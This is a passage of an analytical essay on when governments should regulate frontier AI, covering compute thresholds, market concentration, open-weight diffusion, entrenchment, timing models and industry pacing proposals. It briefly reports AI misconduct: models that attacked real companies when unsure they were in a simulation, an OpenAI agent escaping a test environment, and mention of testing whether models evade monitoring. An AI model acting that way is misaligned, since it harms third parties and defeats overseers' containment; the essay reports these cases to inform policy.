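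More efficient methods cause this problem, while cheaper chips do not, because they lower the price of an operation without changing the number of operations needed. If methods become twice as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now will take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years and fall below the EU's threshold about four months later.

Developers keep training larger models, so the number above any fixed compute threshold rises. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 training operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. A fixed threshold can therefore give regulators more models to supervise each year while missing a growing number of equally capable models below it.

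Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missing models, along with many harmless ones. Regulators could instead set it relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expected about 14 to 16 new models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest, a manageable number. But a relative threshold drops each capability from supervision just as it begins to spread, so it suits a rule meant to find new dangers early but is a poor basis for controlling known ones. The EU's law partly remedies this by letting the European Commission change the threshold and designate individual models below it.

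### What stays in few hands

The leading edge of AI is no easier to reach after ten years of falling costs. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's spending in the third quarter of 2026 alone at nearly $10 billion. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models, even as the price of any given score fell.

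Chip production is even more concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Because chips are physical objects, governments can count and restrict them in ways that are impossible with files. However, smugglers still evade the restrictions. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also came close to the best American models with far fewer resources, so a shortage of chips has not kept Chinese developers far behind.

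This concentration helps regulators. A dangerous new capability will probably appear first at one of a few companies, whereas no one could have predicted so confidently where the next coronavirus would appear. Testers with access to those companies' models can warn everyone else some months before the capability spreads.

Those months also let defenders use the strongest models first. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to Fasano and colleagues, an open-weight model with similar strengths arrived about five months later. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out in June, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

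Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, already thought in June that it was too late to keep such capabilities from malicious users. This doesn't contradict CAISI, because an attacker only needs a model good enough to break into a particular target, and last year's model may be enough if the target is badly maintained.

After finding a vulnerability, defenders must also repair it and get the update to users. Developers of open-source software such as the Firefox browser publish a repair in their code before most users receive the update, and attackers can use the repair to locate the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A five-month lead therefore gives little protection to an organisation that takes a year to install updates.

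Some people think capable AI should spread faster. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, compares today's AI companies to the company that tried to control access to the early web. If a handful of firms owned the only capable models, they could set the price and decide who may use them. A government that took over those firms could do much more harm. AISI also notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to a model's weights.

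Mozilla's opening examples are a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech tools for the Māori language and East African farmers whose phones diagnose cassava disease without a signal. Both need to own their models. These are good arguments for open models in general, but they have little bearing on the most capable ones, since a cassava model that fits on a phone would be far below any limit on dangerous capabilities. The argument that openness prevents a concentration of power does apply to the leading models. But a few dozen independent developers might be enough to prevent a monopoly, while the risk of misuse keeps rising as thousands more people obtain a model. How open AI should be therefore depends on whether someone is more afraid of a few people holding too much power or of one malicious person misusing a model, and nobody can measure these two risks on the same scale.

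### Which measures expire

Filters, account bans and staged release all depend on the developer's control of its model. For any given capability, these measures lose most of their value once attackers can download a model that is equally good at it, which has recently taken between two and seven months. At that point, securing the developer's model against theft no longer keeps the capability from attackers.

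Controls can work again for the next model. A company that releases one model carelessly can still hold back a more capable one and gain another few months. Governments could not repeat the first weeks of the pandemic. But if a capability is so dangerous that one release is enough to cause a disaster, controls have to be in place before any developer reaches it.

Controls on chips last longer. They restrict a given capability less as the compute it requires falls, but training a new leading model still takes many chips. Chip controls also limit how many copies of a model anyone can run, even if the model is free to download.

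Defences that protect the target don't depend on who has the model. A hospital's computers are harder to break into if their software is up to date, whether the attacker's model is hosted, stolen or downloaded, although the hospital will need better defences as models improve. Laws against fraud and hacking apply in all three cases. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA doesn't need to know which model, if any, helped the customer choose the sequence.

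## Entrenchment, learning and the cost of acting later

Laws against fraud and hacking still apply after a capable model has spread, but only if legislators have passed them. Passing them may get harder as AI becomes entrenched, with investment, dependence and political interests building up around it. Entrenchment can happen even if no model ever leaves its developer's computers.

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a government can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that controlling it is extremely difficult (quoted in *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism*, 2018). One of his examples was the car, because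 in 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution.

The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why governments find it hard to both understand a technology's effects and control it. The effects become visible only as companies sell the technology, expand it and build it into the economy, and those same steps make it hard to change.

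Governments faced only half of this dilemma with COVID-19. Waiting was harmful, but by the middle of March 2020 they learned little from it, because they had already seen in Italy's hospitals what an uncontrolled outbreak would do. Waiting to act on AI may also be harmful, but governments can learn much more by doing so.

### Money, habits and lobbying

By late October 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including $1.3 trillion for future leases and $1.9 trillion for other orders (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Some of the leases run for 30 years. Alphabet alone had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The companies count these commitments differently, and some of the money is not for data centres. These commitments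 are on top of the $1.1 trillion in capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft since 2023, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026).

A company with a 30-year lease owes the rent even if a new law stops it from training larger models. Alphabet and Meta are already spending more cash than they take in, so an interruption would hurt them more than it would have a few years ago. But data centres can still run permitted models if a law forbids others. The $3 trillion therefore gives these companies a strong reason to oppose a halt to AI, but a much weaker reason to oppose safety tests before release. That sum may also shrink, since the research firm Gartner has warned, according to Stanciuc, that much of this spending may never pay off.

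AI can be widely used by the public without being entrenched. OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, but many of them could quickly go back to a search engine. It is harder for a company to stop using AI if it has dismissed the people who knew how to do the work, or if AI has written so much of its software that the remaining programmers can't maintain it alone. Slow adoption delays this dependence, so governments have longer to act if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly organisations change.

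Political resistance is already visible. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-machine maker ASML, asked the European Commission to pause parts of the EU's AI Act for two years. That November the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It pointed out that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, so lobbying was not the only cause.

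In 2025, some members of the US Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the attempt absurd because it included no federal rules in exchange. Newer proposals do include some federal rules. Colorado postponed its own AI law from February to June 2026.

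People in the AI industry have funded both sides of the debate over regulation. In August 2025, investors and executives including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched a political fund of more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wants stricter rules. By autumn 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for limits on their own industry, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, notes that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Although Collingridge's account leads us to expect control to get harder every year, the number of people who want restrictions on AI has grown along with the money at stake.

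### A late phase-out that worked

Governments have removed an entrenched technology before. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled hairspray and cleaned electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but production for other uses grew again in the 1980s, and manufacturers lobbied against further limits.

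British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The protocol first required CFC production to fall by half. Later amendments went further, and developed countries ended nearly all production by 1996, 22 years after the original warning.

Entrenchment made the CFC phase-out expensive but did not prevent it. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. Their customers wanted cold food and clean circuit boards and didn't care which chemical they used.

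AI depends on an even smaller number of chip makers, so governments would know where to apply a restriction, but substitutes are harder to find. Although a bank that wants an automated help desk can use a model without dangerous knowledge of biology, an army or a research company that wants the most capable model has no safer alternative, because it is paying for that capability.

The delay also did lasting damage, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level in about 2066. Publishing an AI model is even harder to undo, because copies of a file don't break down over time.

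Ozone is a favourable example because action on it succeeded. Governments have known that fossil fuels warm the climate for about as long as they have known that CFCs damage the ozone layer, yet the world burns more fossil fuels now than it did in 1987. Fossil fuels have far more customers than CFCs did, and for much of that time the substitutes cost more. The Montreal Protocol will be a poor guide for AI if dependence on AI comes to resemble dependence on oil.

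### What waiting can teach

A government that waits can base its rules on failures that have happened. Before 2026, few people would have thought to test whether a model attacks real companies when it has conflicting evidence about whether it is in a simulation. Anthropic now knows to test for this because several of its models did it.

Early rules can also measure the wrong thing. Legislators in the EU and California used training compute to decide which models to regulate, because the most capable models then needed the most compute. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and California's law applies only above that threshold. A rule like this may be hard to correct, because rules become entrenched too. Companies below the threshold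 have reason to defend it, and regulators have built their procedures around it.

But governments don't learn simply by waiting. Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three measurements: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Without such information, a government that waits a year could face a larger industry while knowing hardly more than before. The argument for waiting therefore also supports requiring disclosure early, which costs little and doesn't restrict AI development.

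Courts offer another way to use knowledge that arrives late. The economist Joshua Gans finds in a model of new technologies that making companies liable for the harm they cause often works better than restricting them in advance. A court rules on harm that has already happened, so it doesn't have to guess what will go wrong, as a regulator does. Liability works for a faulty product if the maker can afford to compensate the victims, but it does little to deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company many times over, because the company can't lose more than it has. Amodei wants to add regulation while keeping full liability, and Mowshowitz agrees.

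### The benefits of AI

Unlike stopping a virus, restricting AI can delay medical treatments and scientific discoveries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But he also asks the industry to slow down, because he thinks work on preventing the risks needs time to catch up.

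The harm a slowdown does depends on what it slows. Many people could die if every medical use of AI were delayed by six months. Delaying only the next frontier model by six months would do less harm, because hospitals and drug companies would keep using the current models and are still learning what those can do.

The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model this trade-off in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They assume that a new technology raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be dangerous, and that society learns about the danger over time. If the danger proves real, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. They find that society should adopt such a technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later. Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer, so there is more reason to extend its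 use.

Their most surprising result is that faster improvement can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to productivity. Suppose using AI a year early in some sector is worth 1, but may lock the sector into harm equal to the technology's productivity in each of the next ten years. If productivity stays at 1, the harm adds up to 10, so early use is worthwhile only if the chance of lock-in is below 10%. If productivity grows by 40% a year, the harm adds up to 98, and the chance has to be about 1% or less.

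Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology inefficiently if they don't bear all the damage they cause. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarises their tentative advice as slower deployment, perhaps through a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors. Their result depends on harm rising with productivity, so the model gives no reason to delay AI systems that do less harm as they improve, as driverless cars do.

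### Bostrom's case for a short wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a less cautious conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks aligned superintelligence could prevent most deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He counts only the interests of people alive today.

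His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. (He gets the second figure by giving everyone the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old.) If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. That figure depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

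Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the launch safer. Let m0 be the yearly risk of death before the launch and m1 the risk after a successful one, and suppose that the risk of catastrophe falls at a constant rate k. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place once the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

or immediately, if it is already lower than that. The table uses his life expectancies, which make m0 2.5% a year and m1 0.07%.

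| Fall in the risk each year | Launch once the risk is | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves almost nothing when research makes little difference, and people die in the meantime. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits fall between these two cases, as Bostrom also finds, and most of them last less than ten years. They get longer if people care less about the distant future, because the centuries of extra life then count for less.

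These results average very unequal outcomes. At a risk of 97%, everyone almost certainly dies, and the average stays high only because of the 3% chance that people live 1,400 years. Few patients would accept an operation with those odds if they expected to live another 40 years without it. Bostrom's later models give less weight to each additional year of life, but he still concludes that high risks are often worth accepting.

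Leaving out future generations matters even more. Someone who thinks extinction is bad mainly because of all the people who would never live would wait much longer for a small reduction in risk. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that the paper omits this perspective, which anyone judging the best timing overall would need. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

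For many of the settings he considers, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to general AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Researchers would learn the most from a pause at that point because they would have the real system to study. But Collingridge would expect a pause to be hardest then, because the system would be at its most valuable to the company and country that had built it. Bostrom also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

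### Working out when to wait

A small calculation shows what the disagreement about timing depends on. Suppose that acting now costs c, including any benefits lost. A government that waits finds out whether the danger, which has probability p, is real. If it isn't, the government has saved c. If it is, action now costs m times as much, and extra harm h has already happened. Waiting therefore costs p(mc + h) on average, and acting now is better if

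p > c / (mc + h)

If c is 10, m is 3 and h is 20, the government should act now if it thinks the danger is more than 20% likely. If late action costs no more than early action and the extra harm is only 2, the threshold is 83%. People who agree about the probability of danger can therefore disagree about acting now if they have different views on entrenchment or the harm from waiting.

The English lockdown decision in March 2020 was unusual because the government didn't need precise estimates of m and h to see that it should act. Arnold and colleagues estimated that a week's delay lengthened full lockdown from 35 days to 69, so m was about 2. Even if the delay had caused no deaths, the threshold would have been about 50%, and the thousands of extra deaths put it much lower. By then p, the probability that the danger was real, was close to 100%. For AI, the values of m and h matter, because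 estimates of p for the worst dangers run from about 1% to 75% among the commenters on Krakovna's post alone.

The formula assumes that late action works. If it fails with probability f, and failure brings a loss L, waiting costs p(mc + h + fL). Early action may also fail, with probability e, and the threshold then becomes

c / (mc + h + (f − e)L)

The next table applies this to both examples with a loss of 1,000.

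| Chance of failure | Threshold if m = 3 and h = 20 | Threshold if m = 1 and h = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither early nor late action can fail | 20% | 83% |
| Late action fails 10% of the time, early action never | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| Late action fails 10% of the time, early action 5% | 10% | 16% |

When late action can fail badly, both thresholds are low and entrenchment hardly affects them. The same is true when a danger gives no warning, because a government that waits for evidence never acts in time. But the thresholds are low only if early action is more reliable than late action. If a rule drafted in ignorance would fail as often as late action, f − e is zero and the thresholds return to 20% and 83%. So someone who fears a catastrophe has to show both that it could happen and that the measures available now would make it less likely.

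### Preparing now

Governments can also do something cheaper now that makes late action easier. They can hire inspectors, draft emergency laws, find out where the large data centres are and help hospitals repair their software. Suppose that all this costs 1, halves the multiplier from 3 to 1.5, and reduces the extra harm from 20 to 5. If late action can't fail, the average costs are:

| Chance that the danger is real | Wait | Prepare | Act now |
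|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 10% | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 30% | 15 | 7 | 10 |
| 60% | 30 | 13 | 10 |

Preparing has the lowest expected loss for any probability of danger between about 3% and 45%, so people who disagree widely about the danger could support it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock make a similar argument without the arithmetic. They write that a government that acts too early may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules, while one that acts too late may no longer be able to act effectively. They think building the capacity to govern AI is justified whether one is optimistic or pessimistic.

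If late action can fail, preparing is best over a narrower range. Suppose the loss is 1,000, late action fails 10% of the time without preparation and 5% with it, and early action always works. Preparing is then the best choice between about 1% and 13%, and acting now is better above that.

### Triggers

To use their preparations in time, governments or companies can agree beforehand that some measurement or event will oblige them to act. The trigger has to come well before the danger, because capability keeps growing while people confirm the measurement and respond. If capability doubles every 131 days, as time horizons have since 2023, it grows 2.6-fold in six months. An institution that needs six months to respond therefore has to set its trigger at 38% of the dangerous level, and one that needs two years has to set it at 2%. Most models that reached the 2% trigger would be harmless, so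 for a slow legislature, acting at a trigger is much the same as acting now.

OpenAI proposed a system of this kind in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman expanded on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still want to build smarter AI, but with limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

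OpenAI suggests perplexity as the shared measure. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. If it typically gives the correct piece a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later and published the company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code by receiving rewards for good results. Faisal gives the figures Kaplan used, including scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities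 Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The companies also calculate loss on different texts and in different units, so 0.89 at one company isn't equivalent to 0.89 at another.

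Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would respond. Loss is easy to manipulate, because a company can train a model in a way that makes the number worse without making the model weaker. A company could also shift training from the first stage to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models unintended aims. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faults in some of those environments contributed to recent incidents.

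He wants to add three measures to loss: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers but harder to measure. If companies had agreed to stop when AI doubled the speed of their research, METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic would have been just under the limit. Because the figure has a wide margin of error, the company and its inspectors would have argued over whether Anthropic had reached the limit.

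Inspectors could still make such a trigger work. Anthropic removed most of the evidence from METR's November assessment, but METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. A regulator that trusted the inspectors could act on their conclusions alone. Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, with access to models that nobody else can test.

In Anthropic's other proposal, Amodei calls for a law that would make companies wait after training a frontier model before using it to improve the next one. The law wouldn't require measuring capability. Parekh's essay on the plan, *AI* (2026), gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. If a new generation of models takes four months to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 12%, and a 90-day wait by at most 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers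 could keep using the previous model during the wait.

Both companies have also delayed work voluntarily. Amodei revealed in his second essay that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Constantin reports that in September OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models for a time because one of its AI agents had escaped a test environment. The company says it did so "at a real competitive cost". These delays show that developers can stop quickly, but each company decided for itself when to stop and restart.

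OpenAI's proposal leaves those decisions open for the industry as a whole. Constantin points out that it does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting companies make such decisions. A limit that holds every company in its current position would benefit the leader, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

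Entrenchment makes a voluntary limit weakest when people need it most. A company that reaches a limit has already paid for the next model, and its investors expect the revenue. If the company also decides whether its safeguards are good enough to raise the limit, it has a strong incentive to decide that they are. Legislators can loosen a legal limit too, but they have to do it in public.
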